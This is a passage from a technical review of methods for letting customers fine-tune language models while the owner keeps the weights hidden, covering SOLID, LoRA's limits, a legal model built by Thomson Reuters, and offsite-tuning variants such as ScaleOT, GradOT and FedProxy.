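Most of the ten tasks are yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and six are about contract clauses. In one example about audit rights, the clause lets a party enter the other's information system at any time and download its files, and the right answer is yes. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leans towards contracts and American law, and that it has no long documents and no questions on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. They advise anyone planning to use a model in practice to test it on their own data.

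A customised model should do well on this kind of sorting, and a law firm might find it useful for reviewing contracts. But 94 percent on these ten tasks is very different from being right about the law 94 percent of the time.

#### Did the models train on test questions?

Guha and colleagues designed LegalBench for models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The official training set for each task has two to eight examples, so all 162 tasks together have at most 1,296. Yet Huang and colleagues report training on 90,000 LegalBench examples.

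They must have divided the data differently. *Task organization*, on LegalBench's website, invites users to resample the examples to make larger training sets. But LegalBench averages 563 examples per task, or about 91,200 in total, so 90,000 is nearly all of them.

Huang and colleagues seem to round the sizes of their training sets to the nearest thousand. If so, they kept at most about 1,800 LegalBench examples out of training, but the ten test tasks contain 3,761. Either they tested on fewer than half of those examples, or some of the test questions were also in the training data. They don't describe how they separated the training and test data.

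An overlap between the training and test data would inflate the scores of both the protected and open models. The comparison would still show that a model with a frozen bottom layer can learn its training data about as well as an open one. It would be weaker evidence of how well either model would handle a contract it had never seen, which matters more to a law firm. Even with a clean split, training on thousands of audit clauses and then testing on more of the same is the easiest kind of customisation. A firm with only a few hundred labelled documents would have a harder time, and labelling more can be expensive. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million for labelling 500 contracts.

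### Learning the subject or the form of the answer?

Fine-tuning helped most in the two fields where the prompts contained no solved examples. The three larger models gained 15 to 48 points in law and finance. In maths and medicine, where the prompts included eight and five solved examples, they gained 5 to 11 points.

An untuned model given no examples may score badly because it hasn't been shown what form of answer the test expects. Llama2-7B scored 51.80 in law, about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Huang and colleagues scored these tasks by which answer the model gave the higher probability, so a model with a general bias toward "yes" would do badly even if it could interpret the clause correctly. A little fine-tuning could remove that bias without adding any legal knowledge.

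A frozen bottom layer might interfere more with learning a subject than with learning what form answers should take. If most of the gain in law and finance comes from learning the form, it is less impressive that partly protected models retain so much of it.

SAP-DP, which leaves only the bottom six layers open, provides some indirect evidence. It produced no gains on Llama2-7B, but it did on Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B:

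| Field | Gain retained by SAP-DP on Llama2-70B (%) | Gain retained by SAP-DP on Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 73 | 46 |
| Code | 61 | 5 |
| Finance | 31 | 1 |
| Law | 26 | 0 |
| Medicine | 9 | 32 |

Training six of Llama2-70B's 80 layers produced nearly three-quarters of the gain in maths, but only about a quarter of the gain in law. On Mistral-7B, training the bottom six layers produced almost half of the maths gain and practically none of the gain in law or finance. So improvements in law and finance seem to depend mainly on the layers above the sixth, which SOLID leaves open. That would help explain why SOLID does so well in these two fields.

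The evidence is weak because SAP-DP also adds random noise to the model's outputs, which might do more harm in some tests than in others. The medical results also don't fully fit the pattern, since the prompts included solved examples but the bottom six layers of Llama2-70B gave almost none of the gain.

Huang and colleagues could help separate the two kinds of learning by giving the untuned models a few solved examples in each legal and financial prompt, as Guha and colleagues intended for LegalBench, and recalculating gain retained from the new baseline. Suppose the untuned Mistral-7B then scored 75 in law and the two fine-tuned versions' scores stayed the same. Fine-tuning would have added 13.13 points to the open model and 9.94 to the protected one, and gain retained would fall from 92 percent to 76.

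## Do these tests cover what specialist users need?

SOLID's tests of the three larger models used only LoRA, so they don't show what a customer loses by using LoRA instead of retraining every weight. They also consist mostly of short questions and short programs, while some specialist companies now train models on billions of words of their own documents.

### What LoRA loses before anything is hidden

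Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but on tasks that are fairly easy for modern models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on programming and maths, using the base Llama2-7B model and two kinds of training. Instruction fine-tuning used questions with answers, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary documents, and the model learned to predict the next token, as in its original training. They searched for the best learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

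| Training | Test | Best LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction fine-tuning | HumanEval | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths, instruction fine-tuning | GSM8K | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 20.3 | 29.3 |

In instruction fine-tuning, which trains on questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 performed about as well as full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining it did worse, and the gap grew with more data. Lower ranks did worse, especially in code, where rank 16 reached only 35.8 percent after instruction fine-tuning and rank 64 reached 41.7 percent. Huang and colleagues used rank 32 for Llama2-7B, so even their fully open model probably fell short of what full fine-tuning could do in code.

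The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output, and LoRA limits that number to r. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning produced updates with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than people usually set for LoRA.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examines when this limit matters. The company sells LoRA fine-tuning, so it has an interest in the answer, but the experiments were thorough. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, found the best learning rate for each, and compared losses instead of test scores. On small and medium-sized instruction datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. When a dataset exceeded what the added matrices could hold, LoRA learned more slowly. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

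The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which strengthens the suspicion that the SOLID runs on Llama2-7B used too low a rate. Biderman and colleagues list the same rate and batch size as SOLID's for an earlier project that retrained all of that model's weights on maths problems, so SOLID's rate was probably about a tenth of what LoRA needs.

### Learning a format and learning facts

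A model can learn how to answer without learning much about the subject. Kuaishou GameMind Lab had this problem when building models that play characters from a novel. According to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), LoRA easily taught Qwen3-8B to mark actions correctly and follow a character's profile, but the model learned little about the fictional world. With a higher learning rate it learned more facts but overfitted, so the lab retrained every weight. The report gives neither scores nor the LoRA rank for this comparison, so it is hard to know how general the problem is.

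The number of facts LoRA can store depends heavily on its rank. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to memorise invented phone numbers and false statements, such as Paris being in Italy. Higher ranks stored more, but at every rank recall got worse once there was too much to remember. The form of the training data also mattered. When another model graded answers about recent research papers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.19 after training on the papers' own text and 5.89 after training on questions and answers about them.

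Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results for LoRA in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They trained models on web pages newer than the models' original data, then asked them about recent news. On questions about events after the original data ended, full fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 0.484 to 0.540. LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256, or 73 and 89 percent of the gain. Repeating a training run on this model changed the score by 0.015, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

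This doesn't necessarily contradict Biderman and colleagues. The news models improved only a little, and in the two that Öncel and colleagues tracked, progress levelled off in the first third of training. LoRA may have had enough capacity for everything the models could learn from the news. In the earlier experiments, full fine-tuning was still improving after many billions of tokens. Variants of LoRA may also narrow the gap. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training only one of LoRA's two matrices, by a modified method, beat ordinary LoRA on a 300-question test of new knowledge.

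The hospital from earlier mostly needs the model to learn a format, its house style for letters. The model also has to learn local drug names, which are facts, but there are not many of them, so LoRA can probably handle both.

In the closest published test, Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. LoRA at rank 8 or higher matched full fine-tuning on up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization*, Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi (2026) found that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning at summarizing medical papers, scoring 43.5 against 40.7 on word overlap with a reference summary. They used Flan-T5-Large, an older and much smaller model, and suggest that LoRA's limits helped prevent overfitting.

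Baseten's examples averaged about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, far beyond the 512-token limit in SOLID's runs with 7-billion-parameter models. SOLID's tests included nothing like drafting letters from long patient records, as a hospital might do.

### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do. After continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5 percent on tests of common sense and science, compared with 61.7 percent for LoRA at rank 256. After continued pretraining on maths, there was almost no difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods have learned the new task equally well, though at high learning rates it can forget more.

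Training methods that cause less forgetting can still cause a lot of it. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA substantially reduced older abilities, and a penalty on certain weight changes recovered about 4 points. Öncel and colleagues found, across many training runs, that for every ten extra questions a model learned to answer, it lost about six answers it used to get right.

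SOLID's customisation scores cover only the field each model was trained in. A hospital can't use them to check whether a model that has learned to write good letters has become worse at other tasks, such as following an unusual instruction from a doctor.

### How Thomson Reuters built a legal model

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, seems to have run into forgetting early on. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, and reports that it started with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA, and that the models improved at the targeted tasks but got worse at others. The company's own history, Kardos-Nyheim's *How we built Thomson* (2026), leaves this stage out but warns that specialising a model can damage its general abilities, especially its ability to follow instructions.

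The company now trains open-weight models much more heavily. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how the team started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first adjusted the model's political and social values, producing a version called Snowdon. The team then continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third came from the company's own documents, a third from rewritten versions of them, and a third from general text to limit forgetting. The team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and used reinforcement learning. The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole effort cost about $40 million.

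Chen and colleagues tried LoRA for the continued pretraining too. It reduced forgetting, but the model learned correspondingly less about the target fields, and after the later training stages it was no better than a model that had skipped continued pretraining. Training all the weights aggressively and then averaging the resulting weights with those from before continued pretraining worked better.

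| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (%) | Snowdon (%) | Thomson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Legal document processing | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

The legal training made little difference to scores on LegalBench, the source of SOLID's legal test. Thomson scored slightly lower on it than Snowdon, and the same was true of the smaller versions of the two models. The big improvements were in document processing and on the Harvey benchmark, which tests models as legal agents.

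Before continued pretraining, Chen and colleagues removed text that overlapped with their tests, but SOLID's models had trained on LegalBench examples. A high LegalBench score after SOLID-style tuning is therefore poor evidence that a partly protected model could learn a law firm's knowledge and use it in longer work.

### Do specialists still need to fine-tune?

Kardos-Nyheim recalls that in 2022 and 2023 most people in the field expected general models to master professional work just by becoming more intelligent. They were at least partly right about law. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3 percent on LegalBench, above Thomson, and beat it by 75.9 to 71.0 on understanding contracts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.3 across the ten legal tests, about the same as Thomson. The comparison omits Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5, which appears only in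 a separate chart of cost against performance.

The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Jonathan Choi, a law professor, put questions from a corporate tax class to ChatGPT, Claude and Thomson, Thomson Reuters' own model. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson's answers because they linked to treatises. Lorica reports that Thomson handles only 5 to 10 percent of the work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, which still relies on Claude and other outside models.

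Supporters of fine-tuning can point out that training raised Qwen's legal average by about 5 points, which brought the open model level with Opus 4.8, and that Thomson Reuters can run the resulting model itself. Lorica says its main job is reviewing large collections of contracts, where the cost of each document matters.

The company also ran a blind comparison in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. They preferred Thomson in 63 percent of legal conversations and Opus 4.8 in 26 percent. But Thomson could search licensed legal databases while Opus could search only the web, so Thomson's lead may have come from the databases. In general conversations, where those databases should matter less, the lead shrank to 46 percent against 37 percent.

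The case for training is stronger when a task depends on private knowledge. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own programming system that doesn't appear in public training data. Lorica reports that looking up the documentation gave a pass rate of only 11 percent on the company's coding test. Adding agents and tools got leading models to about 60 percent, but each answer took around two minutes. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that business customers have trained models that beat the leading general ones at the customers' own tasks. However, Thinking Machines sells that training, and customers who failed have less reason to publicise their results.

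For legal questions that draw on public sources, a strong general model with access to the right documents is probably good enough. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the knowledge is private, the volume is large, or the organisation can't use the best general models. In medicine, neither Baseten's test nor the one by Shernazarov and colleagues shows whether tuned models outperform leading untuned ones, because both compared only ways of tuning a model. The hospital should first try a general model with a few of its own letters in the prompt.

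Some law firms evidently want more than that. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that large firms have talked to Thomson Reuters about licensing its Thomson model directly, and that some want to fine-tune it on their own data. Thomson Reuters would then have to decide how much of the model to let them see.

### Training methods that SOLID's tests leave out

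If Thomson Reuters hid a bottom layer, as SOLID does, a firm could in principle still do continued pretraining on the rest, because freezing one layer in 32 leaves nearly all of the model's capacity for new facts. But Huang and colleagues didn't test this, and the amount of data would be a problem. Even with a model as narrow as Llama2-7B, a run of 200 billion tokens would send about 1.6 petabytes out of the secure area, roughly 1,500 times as much as one pass through SOLID's maths examples.

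The averaging step that Chen and colleagues relied on should still work. Suppose an open weight is 2 before training and 3 afterwards, and the new version counts for 30 percent of the average. The merged weight is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. A hidden weight is the same before and after training, so averaging doesn't change it and the firm never needs to know its value.

Huang and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning either. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, and explains this by estimating how much information the model has to learn. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt provides one bit of information, right or wrong, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store that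 information. A partly protected model would therefore also have more than enough open weights, though the position of the hidden layer could still matter.

Speed is a more likely obstacle. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts one token at a time, and every new token needs another trip through the secure area, even when the machine processes many attempts together.

Changing the vocabulary would be the most awkward of all. A hospital might want to make a long drug name a single token, which means adding a row to the embedding layer at the bottom of the model. SOLID apparently leaves that layer open, since it hides 3 percent of Llama2-7B, the size of one ordinary layer without the embedding layer. But the embedding layer sits below the hidden layer, so training the new row would require the secure area to release gradients. Otherwise, the hospital would have to set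 the row another way, such as averaging the rows for the pieces of the drug's name, and train only the layers above the hidden one.

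## Can users train on a reduced copy of the model?

When a provider hides layers in place, the user depends on the secure area at every training step. Offsite-tuning avoids this by giving the user a smaller copy of the model to train on. Xiao, Lin and Han proposed the method in *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) for cases where the owner can't release the model and the user can't release the data. One of their examples is a hospital with patient records.

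### How offsite-tuning works

The method divides a model into a few bottom layers, a large middle block, and a few top layers.

1. The owner makes a compressed stand-in for the middle block, called the emulator.
2. The owner sends the user the real bottom and top layers, with the emulator between them.
3. The user trains the real layers on private data and leaves the emulator frozen.
4. The user returns the trained layers, and the owner puts them back around the original middle block.

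The training data stays with the user, but the trained layers might still reveal something about it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

The owner makes the emulator by dropping layers. Meta's OPT-1.3B, for example, has 24 layers. The user receives the bottom two and the top two, and the emulator keeps eight of the 20 in between, at roughly even intervals. An owner with enough computing power then trains these eight on general text until their combined output is closer to that of the original 20. This is also distillation, but here the owner uses it to improve the emulator.

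Training on the smaller copy is fast. With LoRA, the smaller copy of OPT-1.3B processed 8,525 tokens per second on one GPU, about 6.5 times as many as with full fine-tuning. Much of the speedup comes from LoRA, which reached 3,379 tokens per second on the complete model.

### Three scores that decide whether it worked

On OpenBookQA, a 500-question test of elementary science, the untuned OPT-1.3B scored 23.4 percent. After training, the small copy scored 24.8 percent, and the final model, with the trained layers back in place, scored 29.0 percent.

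The final model has to beat the untuned model, or the training was pointless. It also has to beat the tuned emulator, or the user could keep the emulator and stop paying the owner. Here it beats them by 5.6 and 4.2 points, respectively. Xiao and colleagues also want the final model to come close to full fine-tuning, which scored 31.4 percent, 8.0 points above the untuned model. The final model retains 70 percent of that gain (5.6 / 8.0).

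The same model did much worse by these standards on SciQ, a set of 1,000 science exam questions. It scored 84.4 percent untuned and 92.9 percent at the end, but the tuned emulator scored 92.2 percent. The final model's lead of seven questions could be chance. SciQ questions often come with a passage that contains the answer, so a model that reads well needs little knowledge of science, and half the layers seem to be enough to read well.

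### Better gradients or better secrecy

The emulator has to resemble the middle block closely enough to give useful gradients, but a closer resemblance reveals more of the model to users.

The four-layer model from earlier shows the effect of a poor emulator. Its weights are 2, 1, 3 and 0.5, its input is 1, and the correct output is 5. Suppose the user may train layers 1 and 4, and the owner drops layer 3 from the user's copy. The copy then outputs 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, while the full model outputs 3.

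The copy's error is 1 − 5 = −4, so its gradients are −2 for layer 1 and −8 for layer 4. The full model's gradients are −3 and −12, so the copy's are too small but have the right signs. One training step on the copy with a learning rate of 0.02 changes the two weights to 2.04 and 0.66. With these weights, the full model outputs 2.04 × 1 × 3 × 0.66 ≈ 4.04, much closer to 5 than before.

But suppose the user keeps training until the copy outputs exactly 5. The two trained weights now multiply to 5. When the owner puts the trained layers back into the full model, it outputs 15, because those layers have learned to make up for a layer that the full model still has.

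This problem is smaller in real models because each layer adds its output to its input, so dropping a layer leaves most of the signal intact. The user still can't detect the problem in advance, since only the owner can test the final model. Xiao and colleagues therefore chose their learning rates based on the emulator's score, as a user would have to.

The owner could avoid the problem in this example by dropping layer 2 instead, because its weight is 1. But then the copy would behave exactly like the original, so the user would have the whole model.

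Distillation has the same drawback in real models. This table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is hesitating between at each step, so lower is better:

| Model | Emulator | Tuned emulator | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Not distilled | 30.48 | 19.69 |
| GPT2-XL | Distilled | 17.64 | 14.94 |
| OPT-1.3B | Not distilled | 18.44 | 14.63 |
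| OPT-1.3B | Distilled | 15.54 | 13.15 |

OpenAI's 48-layer GPT2-XL had a perplexity of 20.44 untuned and 13.58 after full fine-tuning. Offsite-tuning kept 11 percent of that improvement without distillation and 80 percent with it. But distillation reduced the final model's perplexity advantage over the emulator from 10.79 to 2.70. Xiao and colleagues still consider the model well protected, though the user has a copy that is nearly as good.

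Other kinds of compression were worse in this respect. Removing individual weights or storing them less precisely produced a tuned emulator that performed about as well as the final model.

### ScaleOT: choosing the layers that matter

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to estimate each layer's importance, instead of dropping layers at even intervals as if all were equally important. It pairs every layer with a harmonizer, a much smaller network that can replace it. The method repeatedly replaces a random half of the layers with their harmonizers and measures the loss on general text. When a combination has a lower loss than the others tried alongside it, the method raises the importance estimate of each layer that combination kept. This procedure also trains the harmonizers.

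The user then trains four of the most important layers, one from each quarter of the model. In the emulator, harmonizers replace the least important quarter of the layers, and the attention matrices in the rest are compressed. Yao and colleagues found that compressing attention hurt the tuned emulator more than the final model, which is what an owner wants.

ScaleOT's emulators are larger than those of plain offsite-tuning. For GPT2-XL, ScaleOT gives the user about 1.05 billion of the 1.64 billion parameters, or 64 percent, while plain offsite-tuning gives the user 20 of the 48 layers. Some of ScaleOT's better results may come from giving the user more of the model.

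ScaleOT also did worse than plain offsite-tuning on Wikipedia text, where GPT2-XL ended with a perplexity of 15.95 instead of 14.94, so it kept only 65 percent of the gain. Leaving the attention matrices uncompressed improved the perplexity to 14.60 but made the emulator much stronger.

### GradOT: compressing without spoiling the gradients

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, treat compression as a small change δ to the model's weights. They want changes that barely affect the gradients but make the emulator worse at its job. Their score for a change is

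‖Hδ‖₁ − λ(g · δ)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the weights. The first term estimates the disturbance to the gradients, and g · δ estimates the rise in loss. A lower score is better, and λ reflects how much the owner values weakening the emulator.

Suppose the owner can remove either of two equally large parts of a layer. Removing the first disturbs the gradients by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.5. Removing the second disturbs them by 0.1 and leaves the loss unchanged. If λ is 0, the scores are 0.2 and 0.1, so the owner removes the second part. If λ is 1, the scores are −0.3 and 0.1, so the owner removes the first.

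These estimates are reliable only for small changes, but GradOT removes 30 to 40 percent of the emulator's weights. The score still seems to help. When Yao and colleagues compressed OPT-1.3B's attention without the score, the final model did slightly worse than the tuned emulator on OpenBookQA, but with the score it did 3.8 points better.

Their tests of λ, the weight given to weakening the emulator's feed-forward parts, show the conflict between gradients and secrecy. Raising λ from zero to its highest setting lowered the tuned emulator's OpenBookQA score by 5 points, from 29.6 to 24.6 percent, and the final model's by 6.6 points, from 33.0 to 26.4 percent.

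GradOT's main advantage is speed. For OPT-1.3B, it reports a preparation time of about 10 minutes, compared with 5 hours for ScaleOT and 60 hours for the distillation in plain offsite-tuning. *PEMA* (2023), which proposes a lighter plug-in module, had already criticized the distillation as computationally intensive and the emulator as too large.

### How the methods compare

All three methods used the same eight question-answering tests. These are the average scores, in percent:

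| Model | Method | Untuned | Tuned emulator | Final model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Offsite-tuning | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| | ScaleOT | 41.9 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Offsite-tuning | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| | ScaleOT | 42.5 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| | GradOT | 42.5 | 45.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | Offsite-tuning | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | Not measured |
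| | ScaleOT | 48.4 | 50.3 | 55.5 | Not measured |
| | GradOT | 48.4 | 50.2 | 55.4 | Not measured |
| LLaMA-7B | Offsite-tuning | 49.8 | Not given | 54.1 | Not measured |
| | ScaleOT | 49.8 | 49.8 | 58.2 | Not measured |
| | GradOT | 49.8 | 52.1 | 58.2 | Not measured |

On the two small models, plain offsite-tuning kept 80 to 88 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the newer methods kept 93 percent or more. Nobody ran full fine-tuning on the larger models, so we don't know how much of its gain the methods kept there. GradOT also improved LLaMA-13B on all four tests, but a lack of resources prevented testing on a 70-billion-parameter model.

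On OPT-6.7B, ScaleOT and GradOT raised the final score by about 2.5 points, but their tuned emulators scored about 50 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for plain offsite-tuning. This weakens the owner's protection, because the user ends up with a copy slightly better than the owner's untuned model.

Much of the apparent gain comes from one test, WebQuestions, which asks simple factual questions such as what currency the Dominican Republic uses. The untuned LLaMA-7B scored zero on it, though it had surely learned some of the answers and probably gave them in the wrong form. Without WebQuestions, ScaleOT's average gain on LLaMA-7B falls from 8.4 points to 4.8, and plain offsite-tuning's falls from 4.3 to 1.0.

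### LLEOT: a copy that is bad on purpose

ScaleOT and GradOT still leave the user with a fairly capable emulator. In *LLEOT*, Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to make the emulator poor at answering questions by itself while keeping its gradients useful, by holding its loss a fixed margin above the original model's.

This works in principle because gradients depend on changes in the loss, not on its level. If the emulator's loss is always exactly 3 higher than the full model's, a change to the trainable layers that lowers the full model's loss from 2.0 to 1.8 lowers the emulator's from 5.0 to 4.8, and the gradient is identical. But the emulator then gives each correct token only about a twentieth of the probability the full model would. Zhong and colleagues report that their emulators still trained the adapter layers well and were harder to misuse.

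However, a high loss doesn't guarantee that the model's abilities are hidden. An owner could take the full model, divide every token's probability by 20, and give the remaining 95 percent to a meaningless extra token. The loss would rise by about 3 on every token and the gradients would stay the same, but a user could recover the original model by ignoring the extra token. LLEOT is surely less crude than this, but an owner should still check what a determined user can recover from an emulator, as well as how badly it performs without modification.

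### What if the user trains the whole copy?

The tuned-emulator scores for offsite-tuning, ScaleOT and GradOT come from training only the few layers the user is supposed to train, but someone who planned to keep the emulator would train all of it.

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FedProxy*, provide some evidence of what would happen. Their method drops half the layers of a model and lets users train everything that remains with LoRA. The owner then copies the trained layers back into the full model. (It is designed for several organisations training together, so the owner also merges their updates.) They compared it with plain offsite-tuning on four question-answering tests and four tests from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. These are the average scores with half the layers removed, in percent:

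| Model | Tests | Untuned | Offsite-tuning | FedProxy's tuned copy | FedProxy's final model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Questions | 46.0 | 47.0 | 42.6 | 59.4 | 65.9 |
| | GLUE | 54.9 | 55.4 | 86.0 | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Questions | 60.2 | 61.3 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| | GLUE | 72.9 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 90.7 |

On GLUE, the tuned copy beat the final model for both LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. A user with this kind of task would be better off keeping the tuned copy, which is half the model, than going back to the owner for the final one. Fan and colleagues argue that the copy protects the owner because it is weak before training, but users receive it in order to train it. On the question-answering tests, which need more knowledge, the tuned copy remained far behind the final model.

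The table also shows that plain offsite-tuning kept between 1 and 13 percent of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. With only 30 percent of the layers removed, it kept between 5 and 38 percent, far below the 80 to 88 percent on the small models.

These figures may understate how well offsite tuning works. Fan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their offsite-tuned LLaMA2-7B classified film reviews correctly only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Other researchers have scored above 90 percent on that task by training a small part of much weaker models. The layers may have trained badly, or they may have trained well against the emulator and then failed in the full model. We could tell which from the tuned emulator's score, but Fan and colleagues don't report it. They also may not have distilled the emulator, a step that made a big difference for GPT2-XL.

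### Medicine, law and science

Several of the eight standard tests cover school science. On ARC-Challenge, the second-hardest of these for LLaMA-7B after OpenBookQA, the untuned model scored 38.2 percent. ScaleOT raised this to 42.3 and GradOT to 41.7, while their tuned emulators scored 28.8 and 32.6. A user who needs harder scientific knowledge would therefore have a reason to go back to the owner. The gap was smaller on SciQ, where the final scores were 95.7 and 95.4 and the emulators were within 4 points of them.

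The eight tests contain no clinical notes or legal documents. The closest thing to a medical result comes from *EMLoC* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which includes PMC-VQA, a test made up of questions about medical images. But *EMLoC* uses emulators for a different purpose, to help users who already have the full weights but not enough memory to fine-tune them.

Ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.9 percent on it, and offsite-tuning with a half-size emulator scored 51.0. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 50.6, so if such a model is freely available, a hospital gains almost nothing by training on a reduced copy of the larger one. On WebSRC, which asks questions about web pages, the smaller model did much better than offsite-tuning, scoring 84.8 against 76.1.

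EMLoC itself scored 52.3 on the medical images. One step of its method corrects for the mismatch in the four-layer example, where the trained layers compensate for something that is missing from the reduced copy but present in the full model. This step compares each original matrix with its compressed version, calculates how much their outputs differ on the inputs that the LoRA update responds to, and subtracts that difference from the update. An owner holds both matrices, so it could make the same correction to updates that a user sends back. But EMLoC also builds the emulator from a sample of the user's data, which the hospital in our example couldn't send.

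### Compared with hiding layers in place

Offsite-tuning needs no secure hardware at the user's site and almost no communication during training. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) reports that offsite-tuning of OPT-6.7B transferred 21.8 gigabytes in total. Split learning, where user and owner exchange data at every step, transferred 30 to 656 gigabytes, depending on the dataset.

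However, the user can train much less of the model than with SOLID, which hides one or two layers in place, leaves the rest open, and runs them with the real hidden layers. Offsite-tuning typically opens four layers and runs them with an imitation of the rest. Nobody has compared the two on the same model and task, but SOLID kept more than nine-tenths of the gain from LoRA on 7-billion-parameter models. The evidence for offsite-tuning at that size is mixed.

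It isn't clear which method reveals more to a thief. Without distillation, an emulator made by dropping layers consists of exact copies of the owner's layers. For OPT-6.7B, the user received 22 of the model's 32 layers, made up of the four outer layers and 18 of the 28 middle ones. *PrivTune* (2025) describes this structural similarity as a risk to the owner. A thief could fill each gap with a copy of the neighbouring layer and train the result, much as in the attacks on SOLID.

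The two approaches also treat the bottom of the model in opposite ways. Offsite-tuning gives users the bottom layers. This helps customisation, since ScaleOT rated the first layer as highly important in both of the larger models it examined. But in SOLID's tests, the bottom was the most reliable place to hide a layer from thieves. Leaving out middle layers, as offsite-tuning does, might protect a model just as well, since hiding a single layer halfway up Llama2-7B worked fairly well. Xiao and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether someone could rebuild the model from an emulator, and Shi and colleagues did the same two years later.

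### Where the finished model runs

After offsite-tuning, the finished model is on the owner's servers. The hospital has trained it without sending out any letters, but to draft a new one it has to send the patient's details to the owner. Xiao and colleagues suggest generating medical reports this way. They say their work covers privacy only during training, and refer readers to other methods, such as computing on encrypted data, for privacy during use.

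The later methods ScaleOT and GradOT keep this arrangement. The user returns the trained layers, the owner assembles the final model, and neither method protects later queries to that model. FedProxy also leaves the finished model with the owner. EMLoC avoids this problem only because its users have the full weights from the start.

Shi and colleagues tested a partial solution in which the user keeps the trained bottom and top layers. For each query, the user runs the bottom layers and sends their output to the owner, who runs the middle block and returns the result for the user to run through the top layers. The trained layers never leave the user, so the owner can't learn about the training data from them either. Training also penalizes bottom-layer output that closely tracks the original text.

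This lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points on four tests. The text recovered by the best attack scored between 20 and 38 out of 100 for overlap with the original, compared with 100 when the owner simply receives the query. That is a big improvement, but as with SAP, the owner could still recover more of the text than our hospital could accept, in some tests more than a third. The hospital would need the finished model on its own premises, and the owner would again have to protect the middle layers on a machine that the hospital controls.

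## Can secure hardware protect the weights during fine-tuning?

When the model runs in the hospital's building, the provider can use hardware to hide the weights in two ways. It can run the whole model inside a TEE that covers the GPUs as well as the processor. Or it can scramble the weights, let an ordinary GPU compute with them, and keep the key in a small TEE.

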